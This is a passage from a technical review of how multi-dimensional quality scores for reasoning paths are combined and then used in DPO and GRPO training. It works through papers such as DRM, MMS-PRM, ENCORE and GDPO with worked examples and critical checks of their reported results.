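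Lv and colleagues also adjust the ideal as they go. After each round of their search for good paths, they take the largest shortfall they have just seen and use it as the new ideal on every dimension. They say that this makes the next round concentrate on the weakest dimension, but the algebra does not bear this out. If the ideal has the same value c on every dimension, the formula becomes

$$g(v) = \min_j v_j + \rho\sum_{j=1}^{M} v_j - c\,(1 + \rho M).$$

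The last term is the same for every path, so c does not affect their order. Paths rank by their lowest score plus a tenth of their total. The new ideal records the size of the shortfall but not which dimension it was on, so it cannot direct the search towards that dimension.

The second term does little to protect a good path from a single misjudged score, though that is one of its purposes. If the judge wrongly lowered C's relevance from 0.7 to 0.2, the first term alone would fall by 0.5 and the total by 0.55. The second term is more useful for breaking ties, such as between a path that scores 0.6 on every dimension and one that scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9.

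MMS-PRM finds its paths by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds many partial paths and mostly extends the promising ones. At each point, it samples three possible next steps and scores each with the formula, continuing to a depth of at most ten steps. A bad step therefore lowers the score of its branch during the search.

Lv and colleagues use less strict scores to determine the preference pairs. They average each dimension over all the steps before applying the worst-dimension formula. Suppose nine steps of a path score 0.9 on visual grounding and the tenth, which relies on a line that isn't in the diagram, scores 0. The average is 0.81, so the path scores higher on grounding than one whose ten steps all score 0.8. The formula prevents strong logic from making up for poor grounding, but nine well-grounded steps can still make up for an ungrounded one. Using the lowest step score would avoid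 this, but one misjudged step could then give a good path a low score.

The final score for a path also includes its answer:

$$G = 0.5\,g + 0.5\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

R is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the example's scores are averages over steps, G is 0.255 for B, 0.035 for D, −0.193 for C and −0.288 for A. The correct paths, B and D, now rank above the wrong ones, C and A, but this is because R uses the known answer. The worst-dimension rule alone had ranked a correct path last and a wrong one first.

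### Counting quality only when the answer is correct

Another option is to multiply the quality score by the answer reward instead of adding them, so that quality counts only if the answer is correct. R1-Reward shows why this can matter. Zhang and colleagues trained this reward model by reinforcement learning to match human choices. It takes a question about an image and two responses, writes a comparison, and ends with the number of the better response.

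During training, they saw comparisons that favoured response 2 but ended with "1". If 1 was the human choice, the output earned full reward, so training reinforced the contradiction. They therefore had a second model check whether the comparison and the choice agreed. But they warn that if this consistency reward is a separate term in a sum, a wrong choice with consistent reasoning can still get a high total, and the model may come to favour consistency over being right. They used this formula instead:

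$$\text{Reward} = \text{Result} \times (1 + 0.5 \times \text{Consistency}) + 0.5 \times \text{Formatting}$$

Suppose each component is either 0 or 1. A wrong choice with consistent reasoning and correct formatting still gets 0.5, because the formatting reward is outside the gate. If consistency were a separate term with the same weight, the same choice would get 1.0, half the maximum of 2.0.

There is little evidence for the gate itself. When Zhang and colleagues removed the consistency reward altogether, the models hallucinated so much that stable evaluation became difficult. This result supports checking consistency, but the experiment didn't compare the gated formula with a simple sum.

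The warning also applies to DRM. When Wang and colleagues combine DRM with an answer check in reinforcement learning, they normalise both signals and add them. In the example, the answer check contributes +1 for B and D and −1 for A and C. Adding the normalised DRM scores gives 0.84 for B, 0.25 for D, −0.11 for A and −0.98 for C. A's fluency offsets almost all of the penalty for its wrong answer. C is also wrong but less polished, so its total stays close to −1.

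With a gate, A and C both get 0. If the quality score is DRM's weighted sum before normalisation, B gets 1 + 0.5 × 0.71 = 1.355 and D gets 1 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 1.31. B ranks first, and a wrong answer cannot rank above a correct one, however fluent it is.

The gate is only as reliable as its answer check. If C's error had left the answer correct, C would score 1.368 and beat B. Gating therefore blocks fluent wrong answers but not correct answers with flawed reasoning. It also loses DRM's ability to rank paths that are all wrong.

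### Setting weights by entropy

Developers can also derive the weights of a sum from the ratings. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *ENCORE* for a safety reward model that scores a response on ten rules, such as avoiding stereotypes about race, gender or sexual orientation. They object that some earlier researchers chose weights by grid search on the benchmark data, which risks fitting the weights to the test. The search also grows quickly with the number of criteria. Ten weights in steps of 0.1 have 92,378 possible combinations, compared with 66 for DRM's three.

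ENCORE bases each weight on the entropy of a rule's ratings, which measures how evenly they spread over the possible values. If p(r) is the share of responses that get rating r, the entropy H and the weight w of rule k are

$$H_k = -\sum_r p_k(r)\log p_k(r), \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 2.$$

Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. A rule with higher entropy gets a lower weight. The temperature τ controls how strong this effect is, and a very large τ would make all the weights equal.

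Li and colleagues chose this formula because, in two collections of safety preferences, ratings on rules with higher entropy matched people's preferences less often. They had the language model Llama3-70B-Instruct rate the responses in about 70,000 pairs on each rule, and counted how often the response that people preferred had the higher rating. The correlation between a rule's entropy and its accuracy was −0.84 in one collection and −0.96 in the other. On the safety tasks of RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2, the entropy weights ranked 88.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. With a different starting model, the figures were 83.1% and 77.7%.

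The pattern rests on only ten rules, and the theoretical argument for it is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues prove that a rule gets almost no weight in training if it does not rate better responses above worse ones. They call such a rule "maximally entropic", but a rule can have maximum entropy and still rate better responses higher. For example, a rule that gives 1 to every preferred response and 0 to every rejected one is always right, yet its entropy is the highest possible with two values because both ratings are equally common.

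A rule can also get a large weight without rating responses correctly. A rule that spreads its ratings evenly over five levels has an entropy of 1.61. One that gives the top rating to 90% of responses and the next rating to the other 10% has an entropy of 0.33 and gets nearly twice the weight, whether or not it picks out the right 10%. A rule with constant ratings would get the largest weight. This would do no harm by itself, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order of the responses unchanged. But a rule that rarely departs from its usual rating, and is mostly wrong when it does, could do harm.

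Li and colleagues tested the method only on safety, so its value for reasoning is unknown. The four-path example is too small for a realistic estimate of entropy, but it shows that the formula does not depend on which paths are correct. Each dimension has four different scores, so all three have the same entropy and get the same weight. A comes first again, with an average of 0.75 against 0.70 for B.

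### What a single number loses

All these rules give each path one number, so paths with very different strengths can score the same. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, A and D both score 0.71, though A is fluent and wrong while D is hesitant and correct. Umer and colleagues argue that a policy trained on such a number will improve whichever quality affects the number most, and that the number can rise while the other qualities get worse.

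A single number also cannot represent preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose a judge prefers whichever path is better on most dimensions, and three paths have these scores:

- X: 0.9, 0.6, 0.3
- Y: 0.3, 0.9, 0.6
- Z: 0.6, 0.3, 0.9

Y beats X on two dimensions, X beats Z on two, and Z beats Y on two. Giving each a single number cannot match these choices, because Y's number would have to be higher than X's, X's higher than Z's, and Z's higher than Y's.

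Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a reward model that can represent such circles. It turns each response into a list of numbers and compares responses in pairs. Umer and colleagues use a version with three dimensions, each of which takes two numbers, a and b, from each response. On one dimension, response i beats response j by

$$s(i, j) = b_i a_j - a_i b_j.$$

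Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score. If each response's (a, b) is a point on a circle of radius 1, the score is the sine of the angle between the two responses. Three responses spaced 120° apart then each beat one of the others by 0.87 and lose to the other by 0.87.

For training, Umer and colleagues sample eight responses to a prompt. On each dimension, they average each response's scores against the other seven and normalise the averages within the group. They then multiply the results by weights that depend on the prompt and add them up. Each response therefore still ends up with a single number, though later than usual. The averaging also loses the circular structure. If a group had three responses spaced 120° apart, each would average zero on that dimension and none would have an advantage.

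They also prove that their method favours a balanced response over one that excels on a single dimension if the latter's weighted losses on the other dimensions exceed its gain. But this is true of any weighted sum. Their contrast with single-score rewards depends on assuming that the single score already favours the unbalanced response.

The method does keep a record of each dimension during training. Umer and colleagues track how much of the variation between responses comes from each one, which would be impossible if only the totals were stored. If these shares move too far from their starting values, they reduce the weight of any dimension whose share has grown and limit how far the policy can change.

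In Umer and colleagues' experiments, the length-corrected win rate rose from 44.2% with one dimension to 56.5% with three, and was slightly lower with six. A model judged the replies, which were to general chat prompts, so these figures don't measure whether the reasoning was sound. The dimensions are learned from preference data, not defined in advance. Umer and colleagues describe one of the three as roughly contrasting factual accuracy with fluency. They acknowledge that the method cannot recover a quality that the reward model fails to represent, and that normalisation amplifies any bias in the reward model.

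## How does the model learn from the scored paths?

Once a combining rule has ranked the sampled paths, a training algorithm uses the ranking to update the policy. Off-policy (or offline) training uses a fixed set of preference pairs collected beforehand, usually with DPO. On-policy (or online) training keeps sampling and scoring new paths as the policy changes, usually with GRPO. Wang and colleagues tried DRM with both approaches.

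### From a reward to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. It starts from a common goal in reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the original model. For a prompt x, the policy π should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] \; - \; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward r over the responses y that the policy generates. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

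The best policy for this goal has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the formula into the goal gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*), which is highest when π equals π*.

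Nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum covers every possible text. DPO gets rid of it by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Putting the policy in training, π_θ, in place of π* and taking the negative logarithm of the predicted preference gives the DPO loss:

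$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

Here y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one, θ is the set of the policy's adjustable parameters, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Each logarithm is a log-ratio, which measures how far training has raised or lowered a response's probability. The margin is β times the difference between the two log-ratios.

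DRM's scores only determine which path is y⁺ and which is y⁻. They don't appear in this loss, so a pair with a small score gap counts as much as one with a large gap. Lv and colleagues partly address this in MMS-PRM by accepting a pair only if its scores differ by a minimum amount.

### Why the chosen path can become less likely

Suppose β is 0.1, as in both Wang et al. and Pang et al. Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.693. Training then raises the chosen path's log-ratio to 2, which makes the path about 7.4 times as probable as before, and lowers the rejected path's to −3, which makes it about a twentieth as probable. The margin is now 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.5) = 0.474.

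Log-ratios of −5 and −10 also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474, but the chosen path is now about 150 times less probable than before training. The loss still decreases because the rejected path's probability has fallen by a larger factor. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which may be worse than either path in the pair.

To prevent this, developers often add a supervised loss, which rewards the policy for giving the chosen path a high probability. Pang and colleagues added it to their iterative training on reasoning problems in 2024:

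$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{|y^+|}$$

Here |y⁺| is the number of tokens in the chosen path, and α sets the weight of the new term. Suppose the chosen path has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −40 under the reference model. With a log-ratio of +2, its log-probability is −38 and the supervised loss is 0.38. With a log-ratio of −5, its log-probability is −45 and the supervised loss is 0.45. If α is 1, the total loss is 0.854 in the first case and 0.924 in the second, so training now favours the case in which the chosen path gained probability.

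On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues reached 73.1% accuracy with the term and 61.8% without it, using the same first-round pairs. Without the term, the chosen solutions became less probable during training, even as their lead over the rejected ones grew. Supervised training on the chosen solutions alone reached 65.2%, but it made the rejected solutions more probable too. Following this training with standard DPO gave only 60.3%. The two losses therefore seem to work best when applied at the same time, at least for this model and dataset.

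Wang and colleagues use the same combination with equal weights, but their formula does not divide the supervised loss by length. As written, it gives a 400-token path with an average log-probability of −0.2 a supervised loss of 80, which would far outweigh the DPO loss. Their training software may average over tokens, as such software often does, which would reduce the loss to 0.2.

The supervised term also makes scoring mistakes more harmful. DPO's training signal from a pair weakens as the margin grows, and at a margin of 5 it is less than 1% of its maximum. But the supervised term keeps training the policy to make the chosen path more likely, however large the margin is. If the judge has picked a fluent path with a false step, the policy learns to imitate that step along with the rest.

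### Which paths should form a pair?

Besides pairing the best and worst of all 20 paths, Wang and colleagues build separate training sets of about 6,000 examples by restricting which paths can enter a pair:

| Subset | Chosen path | Rejected path | What the pair can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answers | Highest score of all | Lowest score of all | Whatever the scores favour |
| Both correct | Highest-scoring correct path | Lowest-scoring correct path | Better reasoning towards a right answer |
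| One correct, one wrong | Highest-scoring correct path | Lowest-scoring wrong path | Correct answers, along with whatever the scores favour |
| Both wrong | Highest-scoring wrong path | Lowest-scoring wrong path | Better reasoning despite a wrong answer |

Only the any-answers set works without known answers. It is also the only set in which a wrong path can beat a correct one. In the earlier four-path example, path A was fluent but wrong, and it beat path D, which was correct.

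Pairing a correct path with a wrong one rules out that mistake, but the pairs may leave out the most useful wrong paths. Wang and colleagues reject the lowest-scoring wrong path, so training does not penalise fluent errors. In the four-path example, they would train the policy to prefer B to C and would never lower the probability of A. Rejecting the highest-scoring wrong path would target the errors that the judge scores too highly.

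Pairs of correct paths are useful when the policy already answers a question correctly every time. The policy learns from such a pair only through the DRM scores, so it may learn sounder logic or just smoother prose. Pairs of wrong paths carry an extra risk because the supervised term trains the policy to reproduce a path that led to a wrong answer. This could still help if most of the path is sound and the error comes late.

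Wang and colleagues also built a second version of each set by picking paths at random within the same limits. In a random pair of correct paths, the preferred path is no better on average than the other, so the model learns no consistent preference. Any improvement from such a set must come from the extra training itself, including the supervised loss on the policy's own outputs. Comparing the scored and random versions of a set therefore isolates the effect of the scores.

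### Different rules for easy and hard questions

In *CoME*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) choose the pairing rule based on how many of the sampled paths succeed. CoME is an agent that operates phone apps from screenshots. At each step, it summarises the screen, plans the next subtask, decides on an action and writes the command to carry it out.

The score for each of the first three stages is its information gain. A separate model estimates the probability of the labelled action before and after reading a stage, and the gain is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first. If a plan raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the gain is log(1.5) = 0.41. If it lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.2, the gain is −0.69. The gain measures how much a stage helps predict the right action, not whether the stage is true. A summary with an invented detail can still have a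 positive gain if it also mentions the right button.

For each action, Liu and colleagues sample ten paths and then apply one of three rules:

- If every path is correct, the chosen path is the best one in which all three stages have a positive gain. The rejected path has the lowest total gain among those with at least one unhelpful stage.
- If some paths are correct, the chosen path is the best correct one, preferably with three positive gains. The rejected path is the wrong one with the lowest total gain.
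- If every path is wrong, the chosen path is the reference path from the dataset, and the rejected path is the sampled one with the lowest total gain.

The paper's formula for mixed samples differs from its description. The formula draws the rejected path from all paths with an unhelpful stage, so it could reject a path that led to the correct action.

Liu and colleagues compared combinations of these rules on two datasets of phone tasks, AITZ and AMEX. The figures are the percentages of actions that matched the label:

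| Pairs used for training | AITZ | AMEX |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed only | 65.93 | 72.15 |
| Mixed and all-correct | 66.98 | 72.61 |
| Mixed and all-wrong | 64.07 | 71.14 |
| All three | 65.96 | 70.04 |

Adding the all-wrong pairs lowered accuracy in every comparison. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gap between the reference paths and the text the agent writes. Adding the all-correct pairs raised accuracy in three of four comparisons but lowered it on AMEX when the all-wrong pairs were also present. This gives some support for training on differences between correct paths, though most of the gains are around one point and the task is very different from mathematics or open-ended questions.

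When DRM pairs two wrong paths, it avoids the gap because the policy wrote both, but the chosen path is wrong. Under CoME's all-wrong rule, the chosen path is correct but the gap remains. A developer can also skip questions that the policy never answers correctly, which worked best in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

### Giving credit to parts of a path

The log-probability of a path is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so DPO raises the probability of the whole chosen path and lowers that of the whole rejected path. If the chosen path has nine valid steps and one invalid step, training also makes the invalid step more likely.

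*2D-DPO* (2024) splits a response into sentences and scores each one on several aspects, which produces a grid of scores instead of a single number. In the path that misreads the museum's opening date, the sentence containing "1918" could score well for clarity and badly for correctness, while the other sentences keep their good scores. Training can then apply most of the penalty to the faulty sentence. But a person or model has to score every cell of the grid, which brings back much of the labelling work that whole-path scores avoid.

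Another approach is to compare two continuations of the same partial path. The loss in Lv and colleagues' MMS-PRM has this form:

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x, y_{<t})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

y_{<t} denotes the shared earlier steps, and y⁺ and y⁻ are two ways to continue from step t. If one continuation reads a bar in a chart correctly and the other misreads it, the preference applies to that reading, not to the steps before it.

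The loss is ordinary DPO, so the benefit comes from the choice of pairs. If two complete paths begin with the same steps, those steps have the same log-ratio in both and cancel in the loss. Independently sampled paths usually differ from the first sentence onward, so nothing cancels. MMS-PRM's tree search generates several continuations from each partial path, which makes it easy to find paths with shared beginnings. However, Lv and colleagues select pairs by whole-path scores and don't explain how a pair of whole paths becomes a pair of continuations.

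### Training on easy pairs first

Lv and colleagues also order the training data from easy to hard, an approach known as curriculum learning. They give each path a difficulty score:

$$D(Y) = \alpha\,\frac{\text{depth}(Y)}{T_{\max}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\|z^* - R(Y)\|_2}{\sqrt{M}}$$

Depth is the number of steps in path Y, and T_max is the maximum allowed. R(Y) is the list of the path's average scores on M dimensions, and z* is the list of ideal scores. The double bars denote straight-line distance, and α balances length against distance from the ideal.

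With α = 0.5, a maximum of ten steps and an ideal score of 1 on every dimension, a four-step path that scores 0.9 throughout has a difficulty of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. A nine-step path that scores 0.6 throughout has a difficulty of 0.65. Training starts with the less difficult paths, so the policy learns from short, high-scoring paths before long, lower-scoring ones.

The formula can reverse part of the difficulty score because, after each search round, MMS-PRM resets its ideal to the largest shortfall from the old one. If the old ideal was 1 and the lowest score was 0.6, the new ideal is 0.4. A path that scores 0.4 throughout then matches the ideal exactly, while one that scores 0.9 is 0.5 away and counts as harder. The formula also rates single paths, and Lv and colleagues do not say how to rate the difficulty of a pair.

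The experiments don't show whether ordering the training pairs helps. Accuracy on a set of multi-step questions about images rose from 73.6% with the search alone to 79.7% with the full system, which adds both DPO and the ordering. Separating their effects would require training on the same pairs in random order.

### Learning from every path with GRPO

DPO uses only two of DRM's 20 paths, whereas GRPO uses every response in the group. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by normalising its reward within the group. Training then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

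For each token, GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. The clip function limits ρ to a narrow range. With ε = 0.2 and A = 1, raising ρ from 1 to 1.2 raises the objective from 1 to 1.2, but going on to 1.5 adds nothing. This stops one batch of responses from changing the policy too much. A KL penalty again holds the policy near the reference model.

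When Wang and colleagues combine DRM with an answer check, A is the normalised answer reward plus a weighted sum of DRM's normalised advantages, one for each of its three dimensions. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the answer advantage is zero and the whole signal comes from the DRM terms. In a mixed group, the answer check usually has more influence, because its advantage has a standard deviation of 1, while DRM's weighted sum would have one of about 0.73 if the three dimensions were uncorrelated. Every token in a response still gets the same advantage, so GRPO in this form is no better than DPO at singling out a faulty step.

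### Normalising several rewards separately

Many developers add up the rewards and then normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loses information. Suppose a policy writes two responses, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the first earns 0 points and the second earns 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second earns 2 points instead, the advantages are the same, even though the second response is now better on both correctness and format.

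Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. The advantages remain −0.71 and 0.71 when the responses differ by one reward, but become −1.41 and 1.41 when they differ by both. DRM already normalises its dimensions in this way. GDPO then normalises again across the whole training batch, so that the advantages don't grow as developers add more rewards. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

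As with DRM's confidence score, normalising each reward separately also stops the one with the widest spread from dominating the total. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on calling software tools, for example, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, while the format reward was either 0 or 1. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music notation into programs, also points out this benefit of separate normalisation.

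Normalising each reward before adding them together preserves less information than some supporters of the method claim. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves that adding the rewards first gives the same advantage to all responses with the same total, whatever trade-offs they make. But normalising first still produces a weighted sum. Within one group, it is equivalent to dividing each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation, so responses with different trade-offs can still tie, though not the same ones as when the rewards are added first.

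GDPO can still give different responses the same advantage, as one of Liu and colleagues' own examples shows. Three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so all three totals are 1. Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages. With equal weights, however, the advantages are all zero, because the normalised values are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second.

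GDPO still performed better in the experiments. It improved accuracy on AIME, a test of competition mathematics, by up to 6.3% for one small model and 2.3% for another, and kept more responses within a length limit. With the usual method, the correctness reward in mathematics began to fall after about 400 training steps. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) later used GDPO to train a model that searches for documents as it reasons. Liu and colleagues' rewards measured properties such as correctness, format and length, so the results don't show how the method handles errors by a learned judge.

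They also found that changing the reward weights often fails when one reward is much easier to earn than another, because training still optimises the policy for the easy one. Their remedy is to give the easy reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold, similar to R1-Reward's gate.

### Stale pairs and the cost of fresh scores

Offline pairs become less useful as the policy moves away from the model that generated them. After enough training, the policy may rarely produce the rejected paths, so lowering their probability further has little effect on its output. It may also have developed new faults that appear in none of the pairs.

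Pang and colleagues provide some evidence that new pairs help. Training for one round on twice as many pairs from the original model gave 74.8% accuracy on GSM8K, while a second round with pairs from the updated model gave 78.0%. The second round also used the updated model as its reference, so the difference may not come from the new pairs alone. In the third and fourth rounds, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 to make outputs more varied, hoping to get enough wrong solutions to build pairs.

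Online training avoids stale pairs, but the judges have to run throughout training. In their GRPO experiments, Wang and colleagues sample 16 responses per question and score them on a separate server. If the reranker runs once per response for each of the three relevance links, each question needs 48 reranker calls and 16 calls to the coherence judge. The coherence judge has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. The policies being trained have about 8 billion.

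GRPO does not necessarily require scoring more responses than offline training. For 6,000 questions, one pass with 16 responses per question requires 96,000 scored responses, while an offline set with 20 per question requires 120,000. But offline, a developer can score the paths once, shut down the judges, and then try several weights, subsets or values of β on the same data. With GRPO, every new setting and every further pass needs new responses and new scores, and each update has to wait for them. Repeated rounds of DPO are a compromise, since the judges run only between rounds and the pairs are never more than one round old.

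## Does training on such scores improve reasoning?

In the four studies with the most relevant experiments, training small models on quality scores made their final answers more accurate, or led a judge model to choose their replies more often. On questions with known answers, average accuracy rose by about two to five percentage points. It is much less certain that the reasoning became sounder, because most of the tests checked only the answer.

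### Choosing preference pairs by quality

Wang and colleagues trained three models of about 8 billion parameters each. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a specialised reasoning model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is not, and Qwen3-8B can answer with or without extended reasoning. The main training pairs came from RewardBench 2's preference questions. The 19 tests covered code, mathematics, science, logical reasoning, factual questions and preferences. Only the two preference tests resemble the training task.

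On Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 39.6% to 48.4% after DPO training on DRM's highest- and lowest-scoring paths. Training on pairs of one random correct path and one random wrong path gave 43.4%. Training on pairs chosen with Skywork, an outcome reward model with 8 billion parameters, gave 42.6%.

Averaging Wang and colleagues' results over all 19 tests, with equal weight for each, gives these accuracies:

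| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 44.5 | 54.2 | 68.5 |
| Random, any answers | 45.5 | 54.4 | 68.5 |
| Random, one correct and one wrong | 46.7 | 54.8 | 67.7 |
| Random, both correct | 45.8 | 54.0 | 68.5 |
| Random, both wrong | 45.2 | 54.0 | 68.5 |
| DRM, any answers | 49.4 | 57.2 | 70.9 |
| DRM, both correct | 48.6 | 56.0 | 70.4 |
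| DRM, both wrong | 49.1 | 57.9 | 70.0 |

The extra training achieved little by itself, as the results with random pairs show. Training on DRM's any-answers pairs gave higher scores than training on random correct-versus-wrong pairs in 56 of 57 comparisons (19 tests for each of three policies). The exception was R1-Distill on DROP, a reading test with arithmetic, where it scored 50.2% with DRM's pairs and 55.5% with the random pairs.

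The 57 comparisons are not independent, because each method produced one trained model per policy, and a lucky training run could raise many of that model's scores at once. The tables contain no error bars or repeated training runs. Some of the tests are also small. AIME24 has 30 competition problems, which each model attempted five times, so Llama's rise from 4.7% to 6.0% means nine correct answers out of 150 instead of seven.

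The tables also leave out an obvious combination, the highest-scoring correct path paired with the lowest-scoring wrong one, so they don't show whether using known answers would have improved on DRM's offline results.

The both-correct pairs support DRM's main claim, because checking the answers cannot rank the two paths in such a pair. On Math500, Llama scored 46.6% with DRM's both-correct pairs and 42.0% with random ones. The both-wrong pairs did even better, at 48.4% against 40.0%, although every path the policy learned to prefer ended in a wrong answer. On RewardBench 2, a wrong answer is only the wrong choice between "1" and "2", so the path before it may still contain useful analysis.

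The results were less consistent when Wang and colleagues used training questions from HotpotQA with supporting documents. DRM's any-answers pairs beat the random correct-versus-wrong pairs in 48 of 57 comparisons. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA with documents rose from 28.3% to 40.8% with DRM's pairs and to 35.1% with the random pairs. But Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 40.5% to 38.8% with DRM's pairs, even though it had trained on the same kind of question.

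Training on wrong answers could also greatly reduce accuracy in this setting. R1-Distill's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA, another test of multi-step factual questions, fell from 26.2% to 16.5% after training on random pairs in which both answers were wrong, and to 7.2% with such pairs selected by DRM. A wrong HotpotQA answer is usually a false name or phrase, and the supervised part of the loss may have taught the policy to produce such answers.

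Wang and colleagues also compared DRM with two published models built on the same policies. DRM did better than RLPR, which is based on Llama, on 18 of the 19 tests and tied on the other, though RLPR came close on Math500 with 47.2%. Klear, which is based on Qwen3-8B, beat DRM on only one test. All models were limited to about 8,000 output tokens. Wang and colleagues considered this enough for almost all cases, but it may have disadvantaged a model trained to reason at length.

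### Do several qualities work better than one?

When DRM's scores only had to pick a path from a fixed set, the weighted mix had almost no advantage over coherence alone. It did better in training, as the averages over the same 19 tests show:

| Score used to choose the pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 44.5 | 54.2 | 68.5 |
| Confidence | 44.4 | 54.5 | 68.2 |
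| Relevance | 40.9 | 51.5 | 70.0 |
| Coherence | 47.4 | 55.8 | 69.4 |
| Weighted mix | 49.4 | 57.2 | 70.9 |

The mix beat coherence alone in 51 of 57 comparisons, including Llama's result on Math500 (48.4% against 45.8%). Its average lead was between 1.4 and 2.0 points. Each figure comes from one trained model per policy, so some of the lead could be due to chance.

A score can be useful for choosing paths but harmful for training, as relevance was for Llama. Choosing by relevance raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 67.2% to 72.3%. But training on relevance alone cut its accuracy on DROP from 56.9% to 27.6%, and on Cruxeval, a test of predicting what code does, from 50.4% to 32.4%. Unlike choosing a path, training changes the policy to produce more of whatever scores highly, including any faults. Yet relevance was the best single dimension for Qwen3-8B, so its effect depends on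 the policy.

DRM's gains might also come from using a larger model as a judge, with the separate dimensions adding little, since the coherence judge is nearly nine times as large as the policies. The Skywork results make this less likely. Training on scores from Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter model, gave averages of 47.0, 56.0 and 69.2, very close to those for the 70-billion-parameter coherence judge alone. The weighted mix beat both. This is probably the best evidence in the paper for using several dimensions, although the two judges differ in more than size.

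Lv and colleagues tested their worst-dimension system, MMS-PRM, on questions about images. They trained InternVL2.5-MPO, an 8-billion-parameter model, on worked examples, then used tree search and three rounds of DPO. A 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct, generated the criteria and scored the steps.

Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 69.4% for the original model, 71.0% after the worked examples and 73.0% for the full system. The search and DPO added about as much as the worked examples. The biggest gain from this second stage was on MMStar, a test of detailed visual understanding, where accuracy rose from 61.0% to 65.2%. Accuracy on ChartQA, which tests chart reading, fell from 88.3% to 87.2%, so the paper's claim of improvement on every benchmark is wrong.

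Lv and colleagues varied how many criteria the judge applied to each step. Accuracy on M3CoT, a test of multi-step reasoning about images, was 74.1% with one criterion and 79.7% with an average of 4.2. This supports using several criteria, but the table reporting these results has inconsistencies. It lists the full system's score on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, as 70.1%, while the main results list it as 67.5%. The printed average for the last row is 79.6%, but the row's three scores average 79.0%.

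The component tests on M3CoT are also hard to interpret, because they start from 67.4% after the worked examples, while the main results give 75.7% for the same stage. The lower figure may be a copying error, since it matches the main table's result for a different model, LLaVA-NeXT. But the component tests also used M3CoT's validation set, which could explain the difference. The full system gained 12.3 points if the lower baseline is right, and 4.0 points if the higher one is.

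Lv and colleagues report that the worst-dimension rule beat a weighted sum. Search with a weighted sum reached 75.3%, compared with 79.7% for the full system and 73.6% for worst-dimension search without DPO. The paper doesn't make clear whether the weighted-sum version included DPO. If it did not, the fair comparison is with the 73.6% result, and the weighted sum did better.

They also show that worst-dimension search found paths whose lowest score was higher than with the weighted sum. This was almost guaranteed, because the search maximised roughly that score, using the same judge. Half of each path's final score depended on the known answer, so the gains can't be credited to the quality criteria alone.

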